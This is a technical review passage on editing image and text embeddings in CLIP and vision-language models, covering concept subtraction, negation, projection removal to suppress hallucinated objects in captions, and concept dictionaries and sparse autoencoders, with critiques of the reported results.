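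As with SIMAT, a good retrieval score doesn't guarantee a good caption. Retrieval succeeds if the edited vector is closer to the right picture than to any other in the collection, but a decoder has to describe the whole scene from that vector.

### Whether CLIP has analogies

Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2025) say in *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences* that CLIP lacks the analogy property of word vectors. Aggarwal, More and colleagues (2026) say in *Seeing what's not there* that CLIP has this property, and give Paris − France + China ≈ Beijing as an example. The two groups mostly tested different things.

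Sam and colleagues gave CLIP pairs of pictures, each with a sentence about how the two differ, such as one saying that the first shows a larger animal than the second. They took the difference between the two image vectors and checked whether it pointed towards the sentence's vector or away from it. Across four image collections, CLIP was right for 51.7 to 54.9 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

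Writing out the test shows why this isn't surprising. With i₁ and i₂ for the pictures and t for the sentence, CLIP is right when

(i₁ − i₂) · t > 0, which is the same as i₁ · t > i₂ · t

The test checks whether CLIP matches the sentence to the lion better than to the squirrel. The sentence mentions both a larger animal and a smaller one, so CLIP has to use word order to tell which pictured animal comes first, and it uses word order badly. An analogy such as Paris − France + China involves no such sentence, so CLIP could fail the test and still produce good analogies.

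Sam and colleagues showed that training can help. They took 1,000 COCO images, had a language model describe the differences between pairs of their captions, and kept about 560,000 descriptions. They then fine-tuned CLIP so that each description's vector matched the difference between the two image vectors. The resulting model, PC-CLIP, was right for 58.5 to 67.6 percent of pairs. Fine-tuning on ordinary COCO captions hardly helped, so the improvement probably came from the descriptions of differences. With such a model, an editor could use a single sentence describing a change as the direction.

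Getting one capital right is weak evidence that CLIP's space supports analogies, as the word analogies of 2013 showed. The SIMAT tests are better evidence. In them, adding a text difference to a picture's vector, even at strength 3, scored only about half as high as searching with the wanted description. This suggests that CLIP has some analogy structure, but it is far from exact.

### Subtracting only what is there

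Aggarwal and colleagues also report that adding the vectors for "cat" and "flower" gives roughly the vector for "cat and flower", but that subtracting a negated concept from a caption doesn't work. This is compatible with the Paris example, where the shared part of the text vectors cancels out.

Their remedy starts with projection removal. If c is the vector of "a flower but no cat" and n is the vector of "cat", scaled to length 1, the strength k follows from the condition that nothing along n remains:

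(c − k·n) · n = c · n − k = 0, so k = c · n

The amount to remove is therefore the caption's own similarity to "cat". Aggarwal and colleagues then add an anchor vector a, which restores the part of a CLIP vector that carries no information about the content:

edited caption = c − (c · n)·n + a

An example with invented numbers shows why the anchor helps. Suppose the caption has a similarity of 0.8 to "cat". An unrelated caption might have 0.5, since even random captions are fairly similar in CLIP's space. These are the results before any rescaling, if a is the vector of a neutral text that also has a similarity of 0.5 to "cat":

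| Vector | Dot product with "cat" |
|---|---|
| Original caption | 0.8 |
| After subtracting the full "cat" vector | −0.2 |
| After projection removal | 0 |
| After projection removal, with the anchor added | 0.5 |
| An unrelated caption | 0.5 |

Full subtraction makes the caption much less similar to "cat" than an unrelated caption would be. Projection removal also overshoots, but by less, and the anchor brings the similarity back to normal. The anchor doesn't solve the problem of overlapping concepts.

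Aggarwal and colleagues tested the method on NegBench, a collection that *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* introduced, with 79,000 examples of searches and multiple-choice questions. The abstract of *Seeing What's Not There* gives these accuracies, including some for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on deliberately altered captions:

| Model | Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
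|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Multiple choice | 25.5 | 67.0 |
| CLIP | Retrieval | 50.9 | 56.1 |
| NegCLIP | Multiple choice | 54.0 | 66.2 |
| NegCLIP | Retrieval | 59.3 | 60.1 |

The gains in multiple choice are large, but they are not due to vector arithmetic alone. Before any subtraction, a set of grammatical rules finds the negated words in the caption, such as "cat". CLIP's vector doesn't make clear that these words are negated. A simple control would be to delete them and embed the rest of the caption, such as "a flower". If that did equally well, there would be little reason to subtract vectors. The rules also fail on sentences such as one about a large, decorative, "but clearly not present, table".

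Someone editing an image vector has already chosen the concept to remove, so they don't need rules for choosing it. But the text vector for "cat" differs from the way the image vector represents the cat in a photograph, and the dot product of the two vectors may be a poor measure of how strongly the image vector represents the cat. Later methods apply projection removal inside captioning models instead.

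Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents negation. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a linear classifier to separate the originals from the negated versions using the hidden states of CLIP's text encoder. At the fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99 percent accurate for three versions of CLIP. This isn't decisive evidence of such a direction, because a classifier can do well just by detecting words like "no" and "without", whatever they apply to.

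To test whether the direction has any effect, they mixed it into the hidden state h at every layer:

new h = (1 − α)·h + α·|h|·w

Here w is the classifier's direction scaled to length 1, and α is the steering strength. Multiplying w by |h| keeps the length of the added vector in proportion to the original. The test used 900 short queries to search 25,000 photographs, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. A vision-language model then judged whether the top picture fitted the query and lacked the negated thing. With the largest judge, steering raised the success rate from 44.9 to 54.3 percent, slightly above the 53.1 percent achieved by a CLIP model fine-tuned on 12 million examples. With two smaller judges, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead.

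Sammani and colleagues used a judge because the usual retrieval score is misleading for negation. For example, many photographs show a kitchen with no people, but the benchmark counts only one as correct. Their result also qualifies Zhu and de Melo's finding that no single difference between sentence vectors added or removed negation. A direction inside the encoder can help because the later layers still process it together with the words of the query, which does not happen when a vector is added to the finished embedding.

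### Adding a wedding, removing a baby

Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, edited image vectors to find out why a classifier labels a photograph as private. They used OmniBind, another encoder that puts several kinds of input in one space, so their figures may not hold for CLIP.

Baia and Cavallaro first tested addition with text alone. For 1,000 random pairs of concepts, they compared the vector for "a, b" with the sum of the vectors for a and b. The average cosine similarity was 0.61, and it fell to 0.53 for three concepts. They take this as evidence that the space is additive, and note that synonyms of "car" had an average similarity of only 0.35 with each other. But a similarity of 0.61 means that the sum accounts for only 37 percent of the joint vector's squared length, and for three concepts the share is 28 percent. The synonyms are also an odd comparison,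 since they are different words, while the joint phrase and the sum are built from the same ones. Comparing the joint phrase with just one of its parts would be more useful.

Adding "wedding" to an unrelated photograph's vector made the vector more similar to "wedding" and changed its similarity to the photograph's original contents little. Removing "baby" from a photograph's vector lowered its similarity to "baby" and also to "one year old", but left its similarity to unrelated concepts roughly unchanged.

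The change in the edited concept is nearly guaranteed. If d is the vector for "baby" and q is the vector for any other phrase, then

(x − s·d) · d = x · d − s

(x − s·d) · q = x · q − s·(d · q)

Subtracting "baby" necessarily lowers the dot product with "baby", even if the picture never contained one. The dot product with "one year old" also falls because its vector is similar to that of "baby". The dot products with unrelated concepts hardly changed, which is more informative because it means their vectors are nearly perpendicular to d, the subtracted vector. Baia and Cavallaro show this with examples rather than an average over many pictures, and it provides little evidence about whether a decoder would drop the baby and keep everything else.

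Their retrieval examples come closer to the wanted captions, although they edited text vectors. Removing "a woman" from "a woman in a green field" retrieved empty fields, and removing "car" from "a red car" retrieved a red object that wasn't a car. That result fits what is left of the vector, but a caption decoder would have to name a particular object, and the original caption mentions none besides the car.

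### One "three" or several

All these edits assume that a direction computed from some examples also works for others. *Do vision models know that three is three?* tests this assumption for images, using 46 vision encoders and ten concepts. Number is the clearest case because a handwritten 3, three raised fingers and three spheres look very different.

For each kind of image, the researchers matched pictures showing two with the most similar available pictures showing three, keeping the total distance between their vectors as small as possible. They averaged the differences to get a direction from two to three. They then measured its cosine with the difference for a pair they had left out of the average, and with the differences for other kinds of image. These are the averages for CLIP:

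| Direction computed from | Dots | Fingers | Digits | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

Every value was higher than for random pairs of images, so CLIP's directions for "two to three" have something in common across kinds of image. But each direction fits its own kind much better. If an editor uses the finger direction to turn two dots into three, only 8 percent of the edit's length lies along the change that a typical pair of dot pictures needs. To make the full change, the edit would have to be about 12 times as long as the change, and nearly all of it would alter something else.

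Across all encoders and concepts, 99.1 percent of directions beat the random pairs on their own kind of image, but directions beat them in only 52.2 percent of tests on another kind. That rate depended heavily on the concept.

| Change | Tests on another kind of image that beat random pairs |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
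| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

The researchers suggest that dogs and horses keep their shapes in both photographs and sketches, and that wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands. A dirty kitchen and a dirty carpet have much less in common. Encoders whose directions were more consistent within one kind of image tended to have directions that carried over better to other kinds. CLIP did much better than an encoder trained only to classify images. For "two to three", the classifier's directions were no better than chance in 8 of the 12 tests on another kind of image.

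Directions computed from one kind of image could also classify another kind, especially in encoders where the directions were similar across kinds. Classifying is easier than editing because the direction only has to put a picture on the correct side of the boundary between "two" and "three", and a cosine of 0.2 may be enough for that. An edit has to move the vector to where the decoder will write "three" without changing the object being counted. A direction from photographs of dogs would therefore probably work better for turning two dogs into three than one from digits or fingers.

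## Removing objects from captions inside vision-language models, 2024 to 2026

Most of the edits described so far change a single vector that represents the whole picture. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP give their language model many image vectors, all of which it can use to generate each word. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied a form of projection removal to these vectors. They mainly wanted to remove hallucinated objects (those mentioned in the caption but absent from the picture), but they also tried to remove real ones. They judged both kinds of edit by the resulting captions.

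### One vector for each patch

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA 1.5 processes a picture. It cuts the picture into 576 patches, and CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each one. A small network converts these vectors into the language model's input format, and the language model receives all 576 before the user's prompt. It then processes them like any other tokens. InstructBLIP also has an encoder, a converting network and a language model, but its image vectors don't correspond to fixed places in the picture.

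If a dog covers thirty image patches, editing one of them won't remove the dog from the caption. Even editing all thirty may not be enough, because CLIP's encoder mixes information between patches, so other patches may also carry information about the dog. Neo and colleagues measured this by replacing some of the image vectors with an average vector and asking the model for a description. The table gives the share of descriptions that stopped naming the object.

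| Patches replaced | Average number | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 47% |
| Also the adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 83% |
| Also the next ring | 60 | 77% | 90% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 9% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 21% |

The experiment used only pictures in which LLaVA failed to find the object once noise covered it, so the surroundings alone were not enough to identify it. Much of the rise from 33 to 72 percent must therefore come from traces of the object in neighbouring patches. LLaVA 1.5's percentages are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests they come from about 40 pictures, although the filtered collection had 4,318. The pattern is probably still real, since LLaVA-Phi shows it too. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports, for three models, that removing an object's patches does far more damage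 than removing the same number of random ones.

### Subtracting a word from every image vector

Jiang and colleagues call their method ProjectAway. It works as follows:

1. Pass the object's name, such as "hot dog", through the language model and take the hidden state of its last token at a chosen layer. Call this vector t.
2. Run the picture through the model up to a chosen layer, and take the hidden state k of each image vector there.
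3. Compute the dot product k · t.
4. If it is positive, subtract a multiple of t. Otherwise leave k alone.
5. Let the model continue through its remaining layers and write the caption.

The subtraction in step 4 is

new k = k − α · (k · t / |t|²) · t

where α is the steering strength. At α = 1, this is exact projection removal. Jiang and colleagues used 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, however, so they went well past removal. The component along t ends up at (1 − α) times its old value, as these invented numbers show:

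| Component along "dog" before | After, α = 1 | After, α = 1.5 | After, α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

After the subtraction, the image patch that had the largest positive component along the "dog" vector has the largest negative one. Bhalla and colleagues argued that negative components like this have no meaning in CLIP's space, but inside a language model they may make the word "dog" less likely.

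To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of a layer for the word vector t and a layer for the image vectors on 500 pictures whose captions had at least one hallucinated object. They rejected any combination that reduced the number of real objects in the captions. For LLaVA, the middle layers worked best (21 for the word and 19 for the image), and many other pairs were nearly as good. For InstructBLIP, most combinations reduced the number of real objects, and the best pair was at the start of the network (2 for the word and 1 for the image). Jiang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's training, which adjusts the language model as well as the converting network, brings image vectors closer to word vectors.

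They chose the strength, α, in the same way. As α rose, more hallucinated objects disappeared, but at high values the captions turned into nonsense that mentioned no objects. They therefore kept to strengths that did not reduce mentions of real objects overall.

### Hallucinated objects go, real ones mostly stay

The standard measure of hallucinated objects is CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with human annotations of the picture. It has two versions:

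CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

If one caption names four objects, one of them hallucinated, and a second caption names four real ones, CHAIR_S is 50 percent and CHAIR_I is 12.5 percent. CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators labelled, so it doesn't count a wrong colour or an invented tree.

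Jiang and colleagues captioned 5,000 COCO pictures and tried to remove every COCO object that the captions mentioned, first one at a time and then together.

| Objects that left the caption | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, edited one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Hallucinated, edited together | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Real, edited one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Real, edited together | 15.0% | 8.3% |

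ProjectAway is good at removing objects from captions when they aren't in the image, but if someone subtracts "dog" from a photograph of a dog on a beach, the caption will usually still mention the dog.

The low removal rates for real objects are partly due to the choice of settings, because Jiang and colleagues had excluded layers and strengths that made real objects disappear. A search for settings that remove a real dog and keep the beach might do better than 6.9 percent, but they didn't run one.

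They also conclude that removing several hallucinated objects together causes no interference, but the rates fell by 9 and 13 points, so there was probably some. The vectors for "fork" and "knife" surely overlap, so subtracting one changes how much of the other is left to subtract.

### What appears in place of a removed object

The totals are less impressive than the removal rates. These are the numbers of distinct objects in the 5,000 captions:

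| Objects edited | InstructBLIP, hallucinated | InstructBLIP, real | LLaVA, hallucinated | LLaVA, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,545 | 14,178 | 4,372 | 15,053 |
| All hallucinated | 2,672 | 14,189 | 3,348 | 15,061 |
| All real | 5,078 | 13,864 | 4,583 | 14,826 |

LLaVA's captions lost 72.8 percent of their hallucinated objects, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell by only 23 percent because new ones appeared. If the removal rate is an average over all the objects, about 3,200 disappeared and about 2,200 were added, or about two for every three removed. For InstructBLIP, the same calculation gives about 3,400 removed and 1,500 added, a net fall of 41 percent.

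The number of real objects hardly changed, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the captions stayed accurate. But the total can stay about the same even when many of the objects are replaced. When they edited the real objects in InstructBLIP's captions, 15 percent (about 2,100) disappeared, but the total fell by only 314, so about 1,800 other real objects must have been added.

The captions printed in the paper show the same thing happening:

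| Picture | No longer mentioned | New or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two elephants in water | A bench and a potted plant | Little else |
| A person eating a doughnut | A handbag and a backpack | A second doughnut and a chair |
| A cat in a cluttered room | Two people, chairs and books | At least three suitcases, shoes and a jacket |
| A kitchen stove | A bowl | A clock; two burners become four |
| A coastline from the air | Boats and people | Several cars on a coastal road |
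| Someone on the phone at night | A bench and the streetlights | A young woman becomes a young man with a backpack |

The elephant caption is what an editor would want. The edit to the last caption removed the bench but also changed the sex of the main subject, a mistake CHAIR doesn't measure. Some of the additions are real objects the original caption missed. Jiang and colleagues count these in the method's favour, but for caption editing they are still off-target changes.

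The edited captions read just like the originals. A language model that can't mention a bench will usually mention another object that belongs in such a scene, and that object may also be missing from the image.

### Why real objects resist

Jiang and colleagues think real objects are harder to remove from captions because the model represents them more strongly. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state partway through the network to get a probability for every word. They define the model's internal confidence in an object as the highest probability its name reaches in any image vector at any layer. Across 5,000 pictures, this confidence was generally higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones.

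Strength alone can't explain why a real dog stays in the caption. ProjectAway subtracts in proportion to strength, so it doesn't spare strong objects as subtracting a fixed amount would. A patch with twice as much "dog" loses twice as much, and at α = 1 every patch with some "dog" loses all of it. Whatever keeps a real dog in the caption must either lie outside the direction of the word "dog" or have reached the text before the edit.

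There is good evidence that much of the information about an object lies outside the word's direction. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to patches of large objects. Even in the best layer for each picture, the most likely word was the object's name in only 24 percent of these patches. Patches on a sweater gave fragments of "diamond" and "cross", which describe its pattern. Jiang and colleagues ranked the 80 COCO classes by confidence and found the right class in the top three for 92 percent of patches showing a toilet, but only 0.5 percent of patches showing a person. They suspect that patches showing people produce words like "skier" or "girl" instead. If so, subtracting "person" would leave most of the information about a skier intact, and the model could still infer that a skier is a person.

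ProjectAway edits every patch, so a large object can't stay in the caption just because it covers many of them. But if each patch keeps a trace of fur or leash that the vector for "dog" doesn't cover, the traces from thirty patches may together be enough for the model to still mention a dog.

Some information about the object also reaches other tokens before the edit. In LLaVA, the edit comes at layer 19, after the prompt's tokens have attended to the original image vectors for 18 layers, and ProjectAway doesn't change those tokens. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's patches and their neighbours to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Even with this attention blocked at every layer, LLaVA still gave about two thirds of its correct answers, so the information can reach the last token through other tokens. InstructBLIP's edit comes at layer 1, before much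 information can spread this way, and real objects disappeared more often in that model. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much.

A model can also infer an object from its surroundings, such as a fork from a plate of cake. Neo and colleagues had to discard pictures in which LLaVA still named an object hidden under noise. Hallucinated objects are supported only by context and learned language patterns, and this edit removed more than 80 percent of them. Context alone therefore seldom keeps an object in the caption, though it may help when a real object has kept part of its representation.

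### Would any disturbance do the same?

A hallucinated object has so little support that any change to the image vectors might remove it from the caption. Subtracting a random direction, or the vector for an unrelated object's name, would test this, but Jiang and colleagues report no such control.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every image vector, so projecting it out changes almost nothing. A fair control would have to move the vectors as far as the real edit does.

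The closest comparison in the paper is an experiment that edited the real objects instead of the hallucinated ones. After this disturbance, the number of hallucinated objects rose by 12 percent for InstructBLIP and 5 percent for LLaVA. Random sampling of words is another kind of disturbance. In a test on 500 pictures, InstructBLIP's captions contained 508 hallucinated objects with sampling and 512 when the model always picked the most likely word. LLaVA's captions contained 618 and 532, respectively.

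So disturbances don't generally lower the total, and the net reductions of 23 and 41 percent probably come from subtracting the right words. But part of the 83 and 86 percent removal rates may have nothing to do with the direction, because a random change could remove half the hallucinated objects and add as many new ones without changing the total.

### When nobody has marked the hallucinated objects

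In these experiments, human annotations identified the hallucinated objects. For pictures without annotations, Jiang and colleagues treat an object as hallucinated if the model's internal confidence in it is below 0.2 for InstructBLIP or 0.1 for LLaVA. When a real object is compared with a hallucinated one, the real object has the higher internal confidence 83 percent of the time in InstructBLIP and 68 percent in LLaVA, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The thresholds misclassify some real objects as hallucinated, but this does little harm because the edit has little effect on real objects.

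They tested this on 500 other COCO pictures against beam search, which extends several partial captions at once, and OPERA, which penalises attention patterns that tend to come before hallucinated phrases.

| Method | InstructBLIP, CHAIR_S | InstructBLIP, CHAIR_I | LLaVA, CHAIR_S | LLaVA, CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 53.4 | 14.6 | 52.4 | 15.0 |
| OPERA | 45.6 | 13.9 | 44.8 | 12.8 |
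| ProjectAway | 43.8 | 12.5 | 42.0 | 12.2 |

The paper swaps the two CHAIR labels in this comparison, almost certainly by mistake. As printed, the figures would mean that only 12.5 percent of InstructBLIP's captions had a hallucinated object, yet 43.8 percent of all the objects mentioned were hallucinated. Even if those captions named nothing real, they would have to name, on average, more than five times as many objects as the others. The paper's results for the 5,000 pictures have the larger number under CHAIR_S. *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the larger number there when it lists ProjectAway's scores.

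ProjectAway cut the number of hallucinated objects by 25.7 percent for InstructBLIP and 23.8 percent for LLaVA compared with beam search. Its improvement over OPERA is much smaller. It also lowered CHAIR_S in two newer models that hallucinate less to begin with, from 23.8 to 17.2 percent for LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2 to 6.6 percent for Cambrian-1. The share of real objects that the captions named did not change in either model.

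### Repairing hidden states instead of deleting from them

In *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that a direction associated with hallucination may also carry something useful. They mainly criticize Nullu, a 2025 method that removes whole sets of such directions by editing the model's weights. Nullu lowered LLaVA's score on questions about text in pictures from 45.9 to 43.0. It also lowered BLEU-1, the share of a caption's words that also occur in human captions, from 0.174 to 0.158. On another model, mPLUG-Owl2, Nullu raised BLEU-1, so suppression doesn't always make captions worse. The comparison didn't include ProjectAway, which subtracts one named object at a time and may do less damage.

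*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) similarly criticizes most methods for reducing hallucination because they also make captions mention fewer of the objects that are really in the image. Leaving out objects can reduce errors simply because the caption makes fewer claims.

Zhao and colleagues propose ResOT, which moves a hidden state to where faithful captions would put it instead of setting part of it to zero. The preparation uses 5,000 pictures, each with a faithful caption and a hallucinated one:

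1. Run each picture through the model with each caption, and collect the hidden states at the last token.
2. Find the main directions along which the faithful states vary, and do the same for the hallucinated states.
3. Remove from the hallucinated directions whatever lies along the faithful ones, and keep the strongest of what remains.
4. Within this small set of directions, compute the average and spread of both groups.
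5. Work out the smallest shift and stretch that gives the hallucinated group the average and spread of the faithful one.

While the model generates the caption, ResOT applies this shift and stretch to the current token's hidden state. The more the state resembles the hallucinated group, the further ResOT moves it.

In one dimension, the repair is

new z = faithful average + (faithful spread / hallucinated spread) · (z − hallucinated average)

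Suppose faithful states have an average of 2 and a spread of 1, and hallucinated states have an average of 5 and a spread of 2. A state at 7 is one spread above the hallucinated average, so the formula moves it to 3, one spread above the faithful average. Projection removal would move it to 0, two spreads below the faithful average. TOMCap uses the same formula to move text vectors into the image region. Aggarwal and colleagues' anchor also returns an edited vector to a normal level instead of zero.

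| Method | LLaVA, CHAIR_S | LLaVA, BLEU-1 | mPLUG-Owl2, CHAIR_S | mPLUG-Owl2, BLEU-1 | InstructBLIP, CHAIR_S | InstructBLIP, BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.4 | 0.174 | 56.8 | 0.156 | 46.2 | 0.174 |
| Nullu | 39.4 | 0.158 | 41.2 | 0.183 | 44.0 | 0.166 |
| ResOT | 29.2 | 0.233 | 30.2 | 0.229 | 39.8 | 0.177 |

Both scores can improve if captions get shorter, because long captions have more room for invented objects and for words that no human captioner used. There is a hint of this in LLaVA's results. With ResOT, GPT-4o's marks for LLaVA's captions, out of 10, rose from 5.72 to 6.77 for accuracy but fell from 6.09 to 5.81 for detail. The marks for detail rose slightly on the other two models.

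A test on LLaVA compares repair with removal more cleanly because it uses the same directions for both. Removal gave a CHAIR_S of 37.8 percent. Repair gave 32.0 percent when it matched only the averages and 29.2 percent when it also matched the spreads. The test also includes a control that ProjectAway lacks. Repair along random directions left CHAIR_S at 51.6 percent, compared with 51.4 percent without any edit, so evidently not every small change removes hallucinated objects. This doesn't settle whether the same is true for ProjectAway, which makes a different and perhaps larger change to the image vectors, while ResOT changes only the hidden state of the token being written.

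Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, keep projection removal but put more effort into finding the direction. They ask a model yes-or-no questions about pictures and record its hidden state and whether it answered correctly. They then learn one direction using two small networks. The first predicts whether the answer was right using only the part of the hidden state along the direction, and the second predicts this from the rest. Training adjusts the direction so that the first network predicts well and the second predicts poorly, which should concentrate the signs of hallucination along the direction and remove them from the rest of the hidden state.

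To use the direction v, they make two versions of each hidden state z, one with the component along v reduced and one with it increased:

z₊ = z − γ·(z · v)·v

z₋ = z + γ·(z · v)·v

The first version is exact projection removal when γ = 1. The model scores every possible next token from both versions, and the method favours tokens that score higher with the first version than with the second.

| Model | Yes-or-no accuracy, unedited | Projection removal only | Full method | CHAIR, unedited | CHAIR, full method |
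|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.0 | 92.5 | 94.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| InternVL3 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.4 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Projection removal alone gives well over half of the full method's accuracy gain and adds only about 10 percent to the running time, while the full method more than doubles it. The gains in captioning are smaller, at least for LLaVA. Cheng and colleagues label their scores CHAIR_S, but LLaVA's 15.3 is close to the CHAIR_I that others report for it, so either the label is wrong or the captions were much shorter. Strengths between 1 and 2 worked best. At 5, the model lost valid content along with the errors, much as ProjectAway's captions collapsed at high strength.

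Other repairs from 2026 also try to be selective. *Revis* (2026) removes from its visual steering vector the component along a vector for the model's language habits. *HulluEdit* (2026) lowered the object-level CHAIR score on AMBER, a different set of images, from 8.2 to 5.3. Suo and colleagues train one network to produce a separate edit for each token and another to decide which tokens need editing. Their method lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_S from 51.3 to 30.2 percent, and adding ProjectAway lowered it further to 27.6. The two methods presumably catch partly different errors, since Suo and colleagues' method edits the text's hidden states and ProjectAway edits the image vectors. Applying Suo and colleagues' edits with a negative strength makes the model hallucinate more.

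All of these repairs steer towards faithful captions in general. Unlike ProjectAway and some methods based on learned concepts, they don't let an editor name an object and remove it. An editor who only needs to remove the word can more simply edit the finished caption. *HaloProbe* (2026) marks suspect objects in the caption and instructs a separate language model to delete them and change nothing else. This should work just as well for a dog that is really in the image, because the second model edits the text and doesn't depend on how strongly the image vectors represent the dog.

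## Editing with learned dictionaries of concepts, 2024 to 2026

ProjectAway rarely removed real objects from captions, probably because much of what the model represents about a real dog lies outside the direction of the word "dog". Other researchers therefore tried to learn the directions from the model's own vectors. A dictionary of these directions also gives an estimate of how much of each concept a vector contains, which an editor needs in order to subtract the right amount.

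### Rebuilding an image vector from words

SpLiCE, the 2024 method of Bhalla and colleagues, still uses a dictionary of words. It rewrites a CLIP image vector z as a weighted sum of the CLIP text vectors c₁, c₂, … of a few words from a large vocabulary. It chooses the weights that minimise

|z − (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)|² + λ·(w₁ + w₂ + …)

and allows no weight below zero. The first term measures how badly the sum matches the image vector, and the second makes every word cost something. If the word vectors were at right angles to one another, the best weight for a word would be its dot product with z minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Words that barely match the picture therefore drop out, and the remaining weights come out slightly too small. To remove a dog, an editor would set the weight of "dog" to zero and add up the rest.

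The sum never quite matches the image vector. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, attribute this to the modality gap and to the different geometries of image and text vectors. An exact sum is possible with a large enough vocabulary, since 512 linearly independent word vectors can rebuild any vector in a 512-dimensional space. But that sum would need hundreds of weights, many of them negative, and would be useless as a list of what is in the picture.

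A sum of text vectors with only positive weights must point in a direction between those vectors. If all the text vectors lay in a plane at angles between 0 and 30 degrees, and the image vector pointed at 60 degrees, the closest such sum would point at 30 degrees. The difference between that sum and the image vector would be half as long as the image vector.

Peirone and colleagues propose GRACE, which deals with this by rotating the sum of the word vectors. It measures the similarity between the picture and every word, uses a small network to lower the scores of irrelevant words, converts the results to positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to sum the word vectors. It then multiplies the sum by a learned rotation matrix, which moves it towards the image region without changing the angles between words. Training requires each rebuilt vector to be closer to its own original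 than to other pictures, and the similarities between pictures to stay about the same, but it doesn't require the rebuilt vector to equal the original.

Both methods lose information when they rebuild a vector. CLIP classified 61.9 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly with the original vectors, 42.9 percent with SpLiCE's rebuilt vectors and 48.0 percent with GRACE's. On flower photographs, accuracy with GRACE fell from 63.4 to 32.1 percent, presumably because the words in its vocabulary don't separate similar flowers. A caption decoder that received a rebuilt vector would be missing this information even before any edit.

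Peirone and colleagues also tried deleting a concept, but measured the effect on the similarity between two videos rather than on a caption. In their example, deleting one concept and rescaling the others lowered the similarity a good deal with SpLiCE and hardly at all with GRACE. They count this in GRACE's favour because the two videos still had the same subject and location. The result is mixed for caption editing, because if GRACE represents a scene with many related words, deleting one of them may not change a caption either.

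### Directions learned from the model's own vectors

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions instead of taking them from a vocabulary. Its encoder turns a vector x into a long list f of coefficients, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from the list:

f = σ(E·(x − b))

x̂ = D·f + b

Each column of the matrix D is a learned direction, and its coefficient in f is how much of that direction the vector contains. Researchers call a direction together with its coefficient a feature. The vector b is a learned centre, and σ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

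|x − x̂|² + λ·(sum of the coefficients)

over a large number of vectors from the model. Many versions drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest coefficients. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to learn, so someone has to name the features afterwards.

The encoder matrix E can recover a concept's coefficient when concept directions overlap, which a dot product with the concept direction can't. In the toy example with dog = (1, 0) and beach = (0.6, 0.8), the scaled image vector contained 0.56 of each, but its dot product with "dog" was 0.89. An encoder row of (1, −0.75) would give 1 for a pure dog and 0 for a pure beach, so it would give the correct dog coefficient of 0.56 for the image.

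An exact solution like this requires at least as many dimensions as concepts. Sparse autoencoders usually have many times more features than dimensions, so they rely on only a few features being present at once, and their coefficients are estimates.

### Keeping or discarding the leftover

To edit a vector, one encodes it, changes a coefficient and decodes the new list. The rebuilt vector x̂ is never exactly x, so the editor must decide what to do with the leftover, x − x̂. If the editor discards it, the edited vector is

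D·f′ + b

where f′ is the changed list. If the editor adds the leftover back, everything cancels except the change itself:

x + (f′ⱼ − fⱼ)·dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of the edited feature. Setting the feature's coefficient to zero while keeping the leftover is therefore ordinary subtraction, x − s·d, where the direction d is learned and the encoder computes the strength s for each vector.

An example with invented numbers shows the drawbacks of each choice. The picture contains a dog, a beach and a boat. The autoencoder has no feature for boats and slightly underestimates the dog and the beach. The editor sets "dog" to zero.

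| | Dog | Beach | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Coefficients from the encoder | 0.45 | 0.50 | none |
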